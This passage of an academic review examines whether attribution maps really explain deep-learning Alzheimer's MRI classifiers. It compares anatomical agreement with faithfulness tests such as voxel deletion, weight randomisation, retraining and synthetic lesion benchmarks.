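The most common argument for trusting an attribution map is that it highlights the parts of the brain that Alzheimer's disease damages. Researchers have no direct record of what a network used in a particular scan, so they compare its maps with the damage that pathologists and radiologists have charted for decades. When the two match, many conclude that the classifier relies on the damaged regions. *ADD-Net+* (2026), a paper on an MRI classifier, reports that its Grad-CAM maps change with the stage of the disease much as shrinkage does, and infers that the model relies on plausible anatomy rather than artefacts of the dataset. *Parcel2Progression* (2026) averages its maps by diagnosis and age, finds them concentrated on the hippocampus and its neighbours, and treats these as the regions most responsible for the predictions.

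### Hippocampal relevance and hippocampal volume

The best evidence for the maps comes from studies that compared them with measurements of individual brains. Böhle and colleagues used 969 ADNI scans from 193 patients and 151 healthy people, and kept all of a person's scans in the same set to prevent leakage. Their network classified 87.96% of the test scans correctly. Among the patients it classified correctly, the relevance that LRP assigned to the hippocampus had a correlation of −0.56 with hippocampal volume, so patients with a smaller hippocampus tended to have more relevance there. The correlation weakened to −0.36 when β, which controls how much weight LRP gives to negative evidence, rose from 0 to 1.

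For guided backpropagation, the correlation was 0.096, not significantly different from zero. This doesn't mean the method failed, because even a correct gradient map can be uncorrelated with shrinkage. In the two-feature classifier described earlier, the hippocampal gradient stays the same however much the hippocampus has shrunk, as long as the evidence exceeds the threshold.

Dyrba, Hanzig and colleagues (2021) made the same comparison on a larger scale in *Improving 3D convolutional neural network comprehensibility via interactive visualization of relevance maps*. They trained a network on 663 ADNI scans and tested it on 1,655 people from a later phase of ADNI, an Australian cohort and a German one. The AUC was at least 0.91 in all three cohorts for Alzheimer's dementia, and about 0.74 for MCI. The AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen patient a higher score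 than a randomly chosen healthy person. In the German cohort, hippocampal relevance tended to be higher in people with a smaller hippocampus (correlation −0.87).

Part of this correlation could come from the way LRP works. The total relevance in a map depends on the class score, and people with a small hippocampus tend to get a high score for Alzheimer's. Relevance could therefore rise throughout the brain as the hippocampus shrinks, including in places that contributed little to the score. Dyrba and colleagues checked this and found a correlation of −0.62 between hippocampal volume and whole-brain relevance. Based on the squared correlations, hippocampal volume accounts for about 76% of the variation in hippocampal relevance, but only 38% of the variation in whole-brain relevance. A general rise explains some of the correlation in the hippocampus, but probably not all of it.

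Dyrba and colleagues also trained ten networks on overlapping parts of the ADNI data. The correlation ranged from −0.88 to −0.44 across them, although their AUCs for Alzheimer's dementia in the German cohort were nearly the same. So networks that perform equally well can produce maps that track the hippocampus to very different degrees. Hippocampal volume alone separated patients from healthy people about as well as the network did, with AUCs of 0.92 to 0.94 against 0.91 to 0.95. The network had plausibly more or less learned to measure the hippocampus, which, as Dyrba and colleagues acknowledge, makes it less clear why anyone would need the network.

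### Overlap with a meta-analysis

Other researchers compare the maps with a summary of where earlier studies found damage. Wang, Honnorat and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Deep Learning Interpretability in Alzheimer's Disease Research*, trained five CNN designs on scans from 502 ADNI participants, about half of them patients. Their reference was a meta-analysis of 77 neuroimaging studies, which together reported 773 affected locations. They measured overlap with the Dice coefficient,

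Dice = 2 |*A* ∩ *B*| / (|*A*| + |*B*|),

where |*A*| and |*B*| are the numbers of voxels highlighted in the two maps and |*A* ∩ *B*| is the number highlighted in both. It is 0 for no overlap and 1 for identical maps. With the most accurate CNN, LRP scored 0.502, guided Grad-CAM 0.54 and integrated gradients 0.55. A linear classifier, the support vector machine, scored 0.363.

A Dice coefficient of 0.50 is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the reference. If the reference covered 30% of the brain, a map that coloured the entire brain would score 2 × 0.3 / 1.3 = 0.46, and one that coloured a random 30% would score 0.30. The figures for the CNN maps are also the best overlaps that Wang and colleagues measured for each method, so they may overstate how well the maps usually match the reference.

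Wang and colleagues suggest that deep networks learn more meaningful features than linear models, but some of the gap between the maps could come from how they were calculated and not from what the models learned. The linear model's map shows activation patterns, which estimate how strongly each voxel varies with the model's output, while the CNN maps trace the output back through the network.

In *Constructing personalized characterizations of structural brain aberrations in patients with dementia*, Leonardsen, Persson and colleagues (2024) included the controls that such a comparison needs. They trained networks on 854 patients with dementia, mostly probable Alzheimer's, and 854 healthy people matched by site, age and sex. The networks were about 85% accurate. They averaged the LRP maps of the correctly classified patients and compared the average with a meta-analysis, using a similarity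 measure that equals 1 for identical patterns. They did the same with maps from a network trained to recognise sex, from a network with random weights, and from randomised images. In a second test, they masked the regions that each map ranked highest over 20 rounds and recorded how far the dementia classifier's prediction fell.

| Source of the maps | Similarity to the meta-analysis | Fall in the dementia prediction after masking (area over the curve) |
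|---|---|---|
| Dementia classifier | 0.64 | 0.231 |
| Sex classifier | 0.41 | 0.009 |
| Network with random weights | 0.40 | 0.002 |
| Randomised images | 0.12 | −0.001 |

Maps from a network with random weights, which has learned nothing about dementia, had a similarity of 0.40. That much agreement evidently comes from the shape of the brain and how LRP works. The dementia classifier scored higher, at 0.64, but reporting that figure without the controls would give far too favourable an impression.

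The masking test separated the maps much more clearly, and it is evidence about faithfulness because it involves running the classifier. Leonardsen and colleagues caution that the test is circular, since regions that matter to a model will naturally drive its predictions. This is a fair objection to using the test to find out where dementia damages the brain, but it is the right test for finding out what the classifier uses.

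Attribution maps can agree with the known anatomy of the disease on PET scans as well as on MRI. *Deep learning detection of informative features in tau PET* compared a CNN's attribution maps with a conventional statistical map of where patients have more tau than healthy people. They showed similar regions, including the hippocampus and the thalamus.

### Scores based on brain regions

A single reference map ignores the differences between patients. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative Evaluation of the Saliency Map for Alzheimer's Disease Classifier*, proposed a volume-change score that takes them into account. Software divides each patient's brain into 95 regions and calculates two numbers for each: the gradient in the region, corrected for its size, and the change in its volume between the patient's visits. The score is the correlation between the two sets of 95 numbers,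 averaged over all patients:

VCS = (1/*I*) Σᵢ corr(*S*ᵢ, Δ*V*ᵢ),

where *I* is the number of patients, *S*ᵢ holds the gradients for patient *i* and Δ*V*ᵢ the volume changes.

An ordinary CNN scored 0.32. When Zhang and colleagues also trained it on scans slightly altered to push it towards the wrong diagnosis, the score rose to 0.51. Hiding blocks of the scan during training, often those with the highest gradients, raised it to 0.60. Accuracy on ADNI also rose, from 85.7% to 90.2%. Zhang and colleagues hid the blocks to make the network use the whole brain, and the higher score may well mean that it did.

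However, the volume-change score can penalise a faithful map, because such a map will be blank in any shrunken region that the classifier doesn't use. The score also requires repeated scans of the same patients, so it couldn't be used on the three other datasets in the study.

*A Quantitative Evaluation Protocol for Assessing the Clinical Usefulness* (Chakroborty and Liu, 2026) weighted each brain region by its importance in Alzheimer's disease and measured how well five attribution methods, all applied to the same pre-trained 3D network, ranked the regions. Plain and guided backpropagation did best, while Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, was unstable and matched the weights poorly.

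This result can be consistent with that of Böhle and colleagues, who found no relationship between guided backpropagation maps and the size of the hippocampus, because the two studies measured different things. A method that outlined the same temporal structures in everyone would rank the regions well, but its maps would show no relationship with the size of each patient's hippocampus. According to the analysis mentioned earlier, guided backpropagation's images also barely depend on a network's higher layers. An anatomical ranking that places such a method near the top is a poor guide to faithfulness. The thesis *Beyond Accuracy* (Chakroborty, 2026) similarly warns that common ways of validating maps can lead to wrong conclusions about faithfulness, and that no single measure is enough.

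Different classifiers can also produce different maps that all look anatomically reasonable. *AdaptAD* (2026) compares several networks on the same task. It divides each region's share of the attribution by its share of the brain's volume, so a value above 1 means more attribution than the region's size predicts. In two of the networks, the attribution falls mainly on the ventricles, the white matter around them and the inferior temporal region. Only in MedicalNet does it fall directly on the hippocampus. Since the ventricles widen as brain tissue is lost, a reader could accept either pattern as evidence that the classifier had learned the disease.

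### How an unfaithful map can match the anatomy

One way is by tracing edges. Convolutional filters respond strongly to sharp changes in brightness, and some attribution methods pass much of that response on to the map. The hippocampus lies beside a fluid-filled part of the ventricles, so there is a strong edge where a neurologist would expect to see colour. As the hippocampus shrinks, the dark, fluid-filled area grows. A map that only outlined the boundaries between tissue and fluid would highlight many of the right places, which may partly explain why a network with random weights reached 0.40. The next section describes tests that randomise a network's weights to check for this problem.

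Group averages can also hide errors, because an average map may not resemble any one patient's map. Suppose that every patient's map gives 20% of its attribution to the hippocampus and 80% to one of twenty other regions, chosen at random. The average map gives the hippocampus 20% and each of the others 4%. The hippocampus is then five times as bright as any other region, even though it isn't the brightest region in any patient's map. The comparison by Leonardsen and colleagues and the cohort maps in *Parcel2Progression* both rely on averages, so neither can show that an individual patient's map is correct.

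Alzheimer's disease also affects so much of the brain that a map is unlikely to conflict with its known anatomy. Böhle and colleagues count the medial temporal lobe and frontal and parietal areas as matching the literature, and they cite studies for each. Because 773 locations have been reported, most bright spots will be near one of them.

Failing to highlight the hippocampus doesn't necessarily count against a map. In the maps of Leonardsen and colleagues, the regions with the most relevance were the nucleus accumbens, the amygdala and the parahippocampal gyrus. The hippocampus was not among the leading regions, which surprised them. Their explanation is that the network detects gaps around shrunken structures, and that LRP doesn't locate relevance to the exact voxel. This is plausible, and it fits the maps in *AdaptAD* that highlight the ventricles. But if a map can be accepted whether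 or not it highlights the hippocampus, comparing it with the known anatomy can hardly ever refute it.

### Maps of flawed models and wrong diagnoses

A faithful map of a flawed model should look anatomically wrong. *Development of an interpretable deep learning system* used a classifier trained on the OASIS dataset to test whether four kinds of attribution map could expose biased models with inflated results. The maps indicated a bias in the training procedure. A score that measures agreement with known anatomy could penalize the maps for revealing this bias, as in the earlier example of a classifier that used the image background.

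When a reliable classifier misdiagnoses someone, the map may still look plausible. Böhle and colleagues averaged the LRP maps of healthy people whom their network had misdiagnosed with Alzheimer's. Relevance was weaker than in real patients but appeared in generally similar areas. They suggest that the network had found structures in these people that correlate with the disease, but less convincingly. If so, the maps were faithful, but the anatomy they highlighted did not reveal that the diagnosis was wrong.

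Leonardsen and colleagues found that the maps of patients whom their classifier had missed were indistinguishable by eye from those of correctly classified healthy people. They conclude that the maps don't make it evident when the model is wrong. For a neurologist, this is a more serious limit than a modest Dice coefficient, because rechecking the map would need to catch wrong diagnoses.

### Evidence that is harder to get by accident

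Defenders of the maps can reply that these objections apply mostly to weak comparisons and less to the better studies. Dyrba and colleagues, for instance, found nearly the same average maps in the German cohort as in their training data, so the maps don't just reflect chance patterns in one sample. But this doesn't rule out edge-tracing, because brains have the same basic layout in every cohort.

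A second reply is that different methods and models highlight the same regions. In *Investigating the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Neuroimaging‐Based Dementia Diagnosis*, Martin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied eleven attribution methods to a CNN and a vision transformer, a newer kind of network that divides an image into patches and learns the relationships between them. Both models analysed single slices from the middle of the brain. Most methods highlighted the hippocampus, the cingulate gyrus and the ventricles. The scans still included the skull, but the highest values in the maps were mostly inside the brain.

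The agreement was less consistent when Martin and colleagues measured it. They compared the top 10% of pixels in the two networks' average maps, where random maps would have a Dice coefficient of about 0.1. On coronal slices, which show the brain from the front, plain backpropagation reached 0.64 and LIME, which hides random parts of the image and fits a simple model to the changes in the output, reached 0.67. On sagittal slices, which show the brain from the side, there was little or no overlap. They also point out that the gradient-based methods all rely on the same learned weights, so these methods are not very independent of one another.

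The correlation with individual hippocampal volumes is the defenders' best argument. The imaginary program that coloured every hippocampus red wouldn't produce it, because its maps would be the same whatever the size of the patient's hippocampus. Group averaging and the wide spread of the disease can't produce it either.

The correlation could also arise in a network that has learned nothing about the hippocampus. LRP multiplies weights by activations, which depend on the scan, so a smaller hippocampus could itself change the relevance there. Calculating the same correlation for a network with random weights would show how large this effect is, but neither Böhle and colleagues nor Dyrba and colleagues report doing so.

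The same problem affects the finding that maps help predict who will develop dementia. Leonardsen and colleagues followed 1,138 people with MCI and predicted progression within five years. The classifier's output, age and sex gave an AUC of 0.889, and adding a compressed version of the attribution maps raised it to 0.903. Martin and colleagues found a similarly small gain in a test on 56 people. The maps contain some information beyond the classifier's score, but it may be information about the scan rather than about how the classifier used it. For example, a map that outlined the ventricles would help with prediction because large ventricles are a bad sign, whether or not the classifier used them.

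A more direct test is to change the brain in the scan and run the classifier again. Dyrba and colleagues did this with the scan of a healthy person to whom their network had given a 20% probability of disease. They simulated shrinkage by halving the grey matter values inside a cube, then moved the cube across the brain. The probability of disease rose most when the cube covered the regions that the average LRP maps had highlighted. This is good evidence that the network responds to shrinkage there. But the cube was 30 mm wide, about nine times the volume of a healthy hippocampus, so it couldn't isolate the hippocampus from its surroundings. Relevance was also highest when the cube just touched the edge of an important region. They interpret this as sensitivity to thinning, but the network may also have reacted to the artificial edge of the cube. Because of the computing time, they ran the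 experiment on only one person.

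## Testing whether a map reflects the model it explains

Comparing a map with the known anatomy of Alzheimer's disease can't establish what the classifier relied on, because the comparison doesn't involve running the classifier. Researchers can test this more directly by changing the scan, the classifier or the attribution method and measuring how the classifier's score or the map changes. These tests don't require knowing the correct map in advance, but they are still uncommon. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging*, a scoping review, found that only four of 32 studies had measured the quality of their attribution maps. The other 28 relied mainly on visual inspection and comparisons with anatomy, or didn't evaluate the maps separately at all.

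### Deleting the highlighted voxels

If a map is faithful, removing the voxels it ranks highest should lower the classifier's score faster than removing others. A deletion test measures this in four steps:

1. Rank all voxels by their attribution.
2. Replace the top few percent with a neutral value, run the classifier again and record the score.
3. Repeat with a larger share of the voxels, for *K* rounds in total.
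4. Average the falls in the score, *A* = (1/*K*) Σₖ [*S*(*x*) − *S*(*x*⁽ᵏ⁾)], where *x*⁽ᵏ⁾ is the scan after round *k*.

Deleting voxels in random order provides a baseline. Leonardsen and colleagues ran a test of this kind, a masking experiment that distinguished the dementia classifier's maps from those of an untrained network.

Hiller, Bader and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Fidelity of Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared several attribution methods this way on MRI scans. The predicted probability of Alzheimer's fell most steeply when integrated gradients or DeepLIFT determined the order of deletion. They end by stressing the role of the reference image. Both methods measure contributions against a reference, and a deletion test also has to replace the deleted voxels with something. If the replacement values come from the same reference image, integrated gradients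 has a built-in advantage, because its attributions add up to exactly the amount by which the score falls once every voxel is replaced, a property called completeness.

The two-feature classifier from earlier shows how much the choice of replacement value matters. For the patient with a score of 2, setting the hippocampal value to zero lowers the score to 0, while setting the ventricular value to zero lowers it to 1. A map should therefore rank the hippocampus first. But if the researcher instead uses values typical of a healthy person of the same age (0.5 for the hippocampus and 0 for the ventricles), either replacement lowers the score to 1, and neither ranking is better.

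A deletion curve also depends only on the ranking of the voxels. Gradient times input gave the hippocampus twice the ventricles' value and SHAP gave it three times as much, but both would get the same curve. A measure called infidelity, which Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues describe in their 2022 review, compares the amounts as well. In simplified form, it is

INFD = average over deletions of [Σᵢ *m*ᵢ*M*ᵢ − (*S*(*x*) − *S*(*x* after deletion))]²,

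where *M*ᵢ is the attribution of feature *i*, and *m*ᵢ is 1 if the deletion removes that feature and 0 if not. In the small classifier, deleting the hippocampus lowers the score by 2, deleting the ventricles lowers it by 1, and deleting both lowers it by 2. With equal weight on these three deletions and zeros as the replacement, infidelity is 0.17 for SHAP, 0.19 for integrated gradients and 0.33 for gradient times input. No map can reach zero here. The separate deletions require values of 2 and 1, but the joint deletion requires values that add up to 2. When features interact, a single number per voxel can't predict the effect of every deletion.

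### Brains with holes in them

Deletion shares the main weakness of occlusion, which is that a brain scan with holes is unlike any scan in the training data. Nigri et al. (2020) argued that covering patches produces unreliable explanations for this reason.

Blacking out part of a brain scan can also imitate Alzheimer's disease, because the black area looks like the fluid that replaces lost tissue. Deleting a patient's hippocampus could therefore raise the Alzheimer's score, and a faithful map would fail the test. In *Visualizing Convolutional Networks for MRI-based Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (2018), Rieke, Eitel and colleagues suspected that their network had responded to the occlusion patch as if it were shrinkage. Because they had rescaled the scans so that zero meant the average brightness at each voxel, even an average patch may not be neutral.

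Researchers have tried several more realistic replacements. *From Classification to Clinical Trust*, a study of brain tumours on MRI, replaced the top 10% of voxels with average values. Nigri and colleagues used the patch swap described earlier. According to the 2022 review, the swap test gave similar maps for similar scans, while ordinary occlusion often did not. The areas that the swap test ranked highest also affected the prediction most, but the results for occlusion's highest-ranked areas were inconclusive. *DBCE* (Peters, 2023) deformed the anatomy in the scan instead of deleting anything, and used the size of the deformation at each voxel as the attribution. The deformed scan still looks like a brain, but this approach only covers evidence that a change of shape can remove.

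Different fidelity measures may disagree with each other. Tomsett and colleagues, whose work the 2022 review summarises, checked whether such measures rank attribution methods consistently across images, and whether measures of the same property produce correlated scores. They concluded that the measures they examined were unreliable. A single deletion result, including the one favouring integrated gradients, is therefore modest evidence until tests with other replacements and measures confirm it.

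### Retraining after deletion

One remedy is remove and retrain, which Hooker and colleagues proposed in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019). The researcher deletes the map's highest-ranked voxels from every training and test scan, trains a new network on the altered scans so that it has learned from scans with missing voxels, and measures how far accuracy falls. If the map ranked the most informative voxels highest, accuracy should fall sharply.

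However, the new network is not the one the map was supposed to explain. Suppose the original classifier used only the left hippocampus and the map correctly highlighted it. After the left hippocampus was deleted, the new network could learn to use the right one, which also shrinks in Alzheimer's disease, and accuracy would hardly change. The map would then fail the test even though it was faithful. Remove and retrain measures how much information about the diagnosis remains in the dataset, not what the original classifier used.

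The position of the holes can also reveal the diagnosis. If the maps highlight the hippocampus in patients and the cerebellum in healthy people, the new network can tell the two groups apart just by learning where the hole is, so its accuracy might rise after the deletion. Using the same deletion mask for everyone avoids this problem, but then the test no longer evaluates individual maps.

The procedure also takes a lot of computation for 3D scans. Testing four attribution methods at five levels of deletion, with ten runs each to average out chance, would mean training the network 200 times. Fewer runs could easily give misleading results, because the accuracy of an Alzheimer's network can vary by several percentage points between otherwise identical runs.

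### Scrambling the network's weights

A network's weights hold everything it has learned. If a researcher replaces them with random numbers and the map stays the same, the map can't be showing what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues introduced this test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), using a network trained on everyday photographs. They randomised the layers one after another until the whole network was random, and compared the map at each step with the original.

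Maps from guided backpropagation and from guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM, barely changed. This is probably because guided backpropagation removes negative signals on the way back through the network. The remaining signal depends mostly on the patterns that the lowest layers respond to, such as edges, and little on how the higher layers combine them into a decision.

In a 2025 article, Chakroborty and two colleagues ran a version of this test on 3D Alzheimer's classifiers. They randomised all the weights at once and correlated the maps from before and after, using one patient's scan and one healthy person's. For a pre-trained ResNet-18, plain and guided backpropagation had rank correlations of at least 0.60, so their maps ranked the voxels similarly before and after randomisation. For DenseNet, the methods that did poorly were Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++. A method that passes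 the test on one classifier can therefore fail it on another.

Two scans are a very small sample. The brain also fills only a small part of these volumes, so if the correlation included the black background, any two maps that ranked the brain above the background would look similar. Chakroborty and colleagues didn't run the test on their third classifier, a hybrid of a CNN and a transformer. Its Grad-CAM maps showed no coherent pattern in the transformer layers, probably because those layers divide the scan into separate windows.

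*XIME3D* (Karagoz, Özçelebi and Meratnia, 2026) is a much broader comparison, covering ten attribution methods and more than 300 configurations on 3D medical scans. It measured how far the maps depended on the scan, the network's internal workings and its output. Integrated gradients and a variant of it produced the most consistent maps and followed the model best, which fits the deletion results of Hiller and colleagues. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of a scan, produced maps that look cleaner than plain gradient maps but responded less to the model's behaviour, another sign that a more attractive map may be less faithful.

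### Why guided backpropagation can still match the anatomy

Guided backpropagation does badly in tests that scramble the network's weights, but it was among the best methods in the anatomical ranking that Chakroborty and Liu published in 2026. These results are compatible because the ranking did not involve changing the network. As noted earlier, a method can rank the regions well by outlining the same temporal structures in everyone, and those outlines come from the scan regardless of which classifier analyses it.

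Leonardsen and colleagues used a network with random weights as a control for LRP. Repeating Chakroborty and Liu's ranking with such a network would show how much of the agreement comes from training. Their ranking used a DenseNet, while the high correlations for guided backpropagation came from ResNet-18, so comparing the two directly would require running both tests on the same network.

### Criticism of the randomisation test

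Later work has questioned whether randomisation tests can rank attribution methods. Binder and colleagues, in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2023), showed that maps containing no information can score very well on these tests. For example, a program that returned new random noise each time would produce maps with a correlation close to zero, which is the ideal result.

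A faithful method can also produce a map that partly resembles the original after randomisation. When researchers randomise only the higher layers, the lower layers still respond strongly to the same parts of the scan. Strong responses tend to affect the output whatever the random weights above them are, so a faithful map of the randomised network should still highlight some of the same places. A moderate correlation between the two maps is therefore hard to interpret, and small differences between methods are not a good reason to choose one over another.

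The test is more useful as a minimum requirement, which is how *CSFINet-Based Multimodal MRI Image Segmentation and Survival Prediction* describes it in a study of brain tumours. A map fails if it stays almost identical when all the model's weights are random, but passing means only that the map depends on the weights in some way.

### Training the same network again

A network starts training from random weights and sees the scans in a random order, so two runs on the same data produce different networks. Eitel and Ritter (2019), in *Testing the robustness of attribution methods for convolutional neural networks*, trained one CNN design ten times on ADNI scans from 344 people. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for patients and healthy people, ranged from 83% to 90%.

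The average guided backpropagation maps differed visibly between runs. Only some highlighted the hippocampus, and in a few, much of the attribution fell in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that doctors don't usually associate with early Alzheimer's. Maps from the other three methods varied in similar ways. A team that had trained the network only once could have published any of these maps as the explanation.

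Eitel and Ritter then listed the ten brain regions with the highest attribution in each run and measured how many of them two runs had in common, on average:

| Method | Ranked by total attribution | Ranked by average per voxel | Ranked by ratio to healthy people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 73% | 69% | 46% |
| Guided backpropagation | 97% | 81% | 69% |
| LRP | 97% | 88% | 78% |
| Occlusion | 85% | 74% | 68% |

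The 97% figures arise partly because totals are biased towards large regions, here the white matter and the cerebellum. LRP was the most consistent method on all three measures, followed by guided backpropagation. Eitel and Ritter strongly prefer methods that give similar results across runs.

That conclusion assumes that the ten networks used the same parts of the brain. If they didn't, a faithful method should produce ten different maps, and the most consistent method would be the least faithful. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues make this objection in their review and add that the consistency of guided backpropagation fits its failure in the randomisation test. But its maps changed visibly from run to run, so they can't be completely independent of the weights. Retraining also changes the lowest layers, which may explain the differences.

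### An unstable explanation or a different model

To find out whether the method or the network is unstable, researchers have to vary one while holding the other fixed. Thibeau-Sutre, Colliot and colleagues (2019), in *Visualization approach to assess the robustness of neural networks*, did this with a CNN trained on maps that give each voxel's probability of containing grey matter. They searched for the smallest, smoothest mask that would make the network classify patients as healthy. The mask set voxels to 1, which simulates restoring lost grey matter rather than removing tissue. This works for grey matter maps, but setting voxels to a fixed brightness in an ordinary MRI scan would distort the image meaninglessly.

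To compare the masks, they measured how similarly the masks were distributed over 120 brain regions, where 1 means identical. They also applied a mask made for one case to another case and measured the probability of Alzheimer's that remained. A low probability means that the mask also worked for the second case.

| Masks compared | Similarity across regions | Remaining probability of Alzheimer's |
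|---|---|---|
| Same network, American and Australian patients | 0.89 to 0.99 | below 0.001 |
| Same network, same patient at different visits | 0.94 | 0.11 |
| Same network, different patients | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Retrained network, same training data | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Retrained network, different training data | 0.65 | 0.78 |

For a fixed network, the masks hardly changed from one group of patients to another, so the method itself was fairly stable. Retraining on the same data changed the masks a great deal, although networks trained on different splits of the data all had accuracies between 86% and 90% on the ADNI test set. With a mask that made one network classify patients as healthy, another network still gave them an average 82% probability of Alzheimer's. This is good evidence that the networks had learned to rely on different voxels and that their maps differed for that reason.

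The second column has another possible explanation. The 2022 review warns that an optimised mask can exploit quirks of one network by adding artefacts to the image instead of covering the regions that matter. Such a mask would also fail on a retrained network, even if both networks used the same tissue. The lower similarity across regions suggests that artefacts don't fully explain the result. The networks also had a lot in common, as the five masks for networks trained on different splits all had a hippocampus and a parahippocampal gyrus among their top five regions.

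In the table, retraining seems to change a map more than switching to a different patient does. But the search for individual patients' masks used penalties 100 times stronger than the search for group masks, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Either way, if a hospital replaced its classifier with a retrained version of equal accuracy, the map for the same scan could highlight different tissue, and each map could be faithful to its own classifier.

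*AdaptAD* compares seven classifiers, some of them pretrained on large image collections, using the same participants and the same SmoothGrad procedure. In MedicalNet's maps, the medial temporal lobe received 2.7 times the share of attribution that its volume would predict, compared with 1.6 times in the maps from the AdaptAD classifier. Because the procedure was the same, the gap must come from the classifiers, but it could reflect their architecture more than what they learned. Maps from untrained versions of the same networks would help to separate the two.

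### Stability as a measure of quality

Recent work has nevertheless promoted stability as a test of explanations. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proposes an index of how consistent explanations remain under small changes and natural shifts in the data. *Establishing the robustness metric as a scalable proxy for clinical relevance* (2026) makes a stronger case using brain scans from ADNI and UK Biobank, a large British health study. It compares seven scores for attribution maps across eight attribution methods and several network architectures. Many common scores had almost no correlation with clinical evidence, and network architecture often distorted them. Only the stability of maps across random starting weights consistently matched measurements of brain structure and radiologists' judgements.

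This result is useful for choosing maps that radiologists will find plausible, but it doesn't establish that stable maps are faithful, because the study's clinical evidence is a form of anatomical agreement. A method that outlined the same structures for every network would be perfectly stable, and radiologists could also find its maps plausible. If retrained networks use different tissue, as the 2019 experiment suggests, a high stability score could mean that the method has missed the difference.

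### Comparing different methods on one network

Another approach is to keep the network fixed and change the attribution method. Rieke and colleagues trained a CNN that was 77% accurate and computed maps with plain gradients, guided backpropagation, occlusion by a moving cube, and occlusion of whole brain regions. They averaged each method's maps over the patients in the test set and calculated the distance between every two averages,

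*D* = √Σᵢ(*A*ᵢ − *B*ᵢ)²,

where *A*ᵢ and *B*ᵢ are the values of the two average maps at voxel *i*. In units of 10⁻⁴, the gradient map was 4.1 from guided backpropagation and 5.2 from cube occlusion. The map from occluding whole regions was between 11.2 and 11.5 from each of the others.

The four methods agreed much better on the most important region. All ranked the middle temporal gyrus first, but its share of the total attribution ranged from 6% for plain gradients to 30% for region occlusion. How well the methods agree therefore depends on whether a researcher compares rankings or amounts. The distance *D* also increases when one map is more concentrated than another, even if both peak in the same place. This may explain why region occlusion was almost equally far from the other three.

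Rieke and colleagues sensibly recommend comparing several methods instead of trusting one. But gradients and occlusion measure different effects, so their maps can disagree without either being wrong. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) therefore limits such comparisons to methods with the same goal. It reports that even SHAP and LIME, which both explain predictions by varying the input, rarely agreed in some studies.

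The same paper adds a second condition, that explanations should differ when the models differ. This addresses the main weakness of agreement as a test, because two methods that trace edges in the scan would agree on every network. For an Alzheimer's classifier, a researcher could compute the maps for the trained network and a scrambled copy. If the methods agree equally well on both, their agreement probably comes from the scan or from the mathematics they share.

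### What passing all four tests would establish

Suppose the map for the 72-year-old woman with memory complaints highlights her hippocampus and does well in every test. Deleting the highlighted voxels lowers her score quickly, and scrambling the network's weights destroys the pattern. Retrained networks produce similar maps, and so does a second method with the same goal but different mathematics. Together, these results would be strong evidence that her score depends on that part of the scan and that the pattern comes from what the network learned in training.

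These tests wouldn't show which feature of the hippocampus matters to the network. It could be responding to the size of the hippocampus, its brightness or the edge between tissue and fluid, and all three would highlight the same voxels. The tests also wouldn't confirm the size of each attribution, since most of them compare rankings or overall patterns. Checking these details takes an experiment with a known answer, such as one in which the researcher adds a lesion to the scan.

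A map could also pass these tests by faithfully reflecting a classifier with a fault so serious that nobody should use it. If skull-stripping left a trace that differed between patients and healthy people, and the classifier relied on it, deleting the trace would lower the score. Retrained networks would probably find the trace again because it is in the data.

A faithful map can also fail a test. It may do badly in a deletion test because the deleted region looks like brain shrinkage, or change after retraining because the new network uses different tissue. Two sound methods may disagree because they measure different things. A map fails most clearly when it stays the same after all the network's weights are randomized, because nothing the network learned about Alzheimer's disease is left for the map to show.

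## Experiments in which the right explanation is known

With real brain scans, nobody can check whether an attribution map is right, because nobody knows in advance which voxels the classifier uses. With artificial images, researchers choose which pixels differ between the classes, so they know where the distinguishing information is. If nothing else distinguishes the classes, a network that classifies the images accurately must be using at least some of those pixels. If its attribution map mostly highlights other parts of the image, the researchers need to explain why.

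The explanation treated as right in these experiments describes how the researcher made the images, which isn't quite the same as how the network uses them. A network may need only a few of the informative pixels, and pixels that carry no information about the class may also improve its accuracy. Much of the disagreement over these experiments comes from this difference.

### Artificial lesions in real brain scans

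Oliveira, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking the influence of pre-training on explanation performance in MR image classification*, applied this idea to brain scans. They took two-dimensional T1-weighted slices from 1,007 healthy adults aged 22 to 37 and added three to five artificial lesions to each slice. The lesions in a slice were either all round or all irregular, and the network's task was to classify them as one or the other. They measured roundness by comparing each shape with a circle of the same perimeter, on a scale where a circle scores 1. Round lesions scored above 0.8 and irregular ones below 0.4. The lesions were placed at random inside the brain, so their location did not indicate their type.

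The score for a map is its precision,

precision = |Top*ₙ* ∩ *L*| / *n*,

where *L* is the set of lesion pixels, *n* is their number, and Top*ₙ* contains the *n* pixels with the highest absolute attribution. A perfect map scores 1. A random ranking scores about the share of the image that the lesions cover, so 0.02 if they cover 2% of it. For comparison, Oliveira and colleagues also scored maps from an untrained network and the output of two edge filters, Sobel and Laplace. These filters outline sharp changes in brightness and don't use a network at all.

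Oliveira and colleagues also tested pre-training, in which a network first learns a different task with more data. Half of the networks had learned to recognise objects in ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and the other half to tell men's brain slices from women's. The researchers then trained the networks on the lesions, adjusting between one and all five blocks of convolutional layers and freezing the rest. All the networks exceeded 90% accuracy except those with only one adjusted block.

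They scored the maps on 2,371 test slices that every network had classified correctly. Methods differed greatly even on the same network. In the example maps, most methods marked most, but generally not all, of the lesions. Deconvolution, a close relative of guided backpropagation, produced the noisiest maps. On networks pre-trained with photographs, its maps showed a regular grid roughly in the shape of the brain. This pre-training also degraded the maps from guided backpropagation, though less. When only one or two blocks had learned from the lesions, pre-training with photographs made the maps worse for every method.

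The networks pre-trained on photographs were nevertheless more accurate. More accurate networks generally had better maps, so Oliveira and colleagues repeated the comparison with networks of similar accuracy. Among these, the networks pre-trained on brain scans had better maps for every method. A developer choosing between the two kinds of pre-training by accuracy alone would therefore have picked the one with less precise maps.

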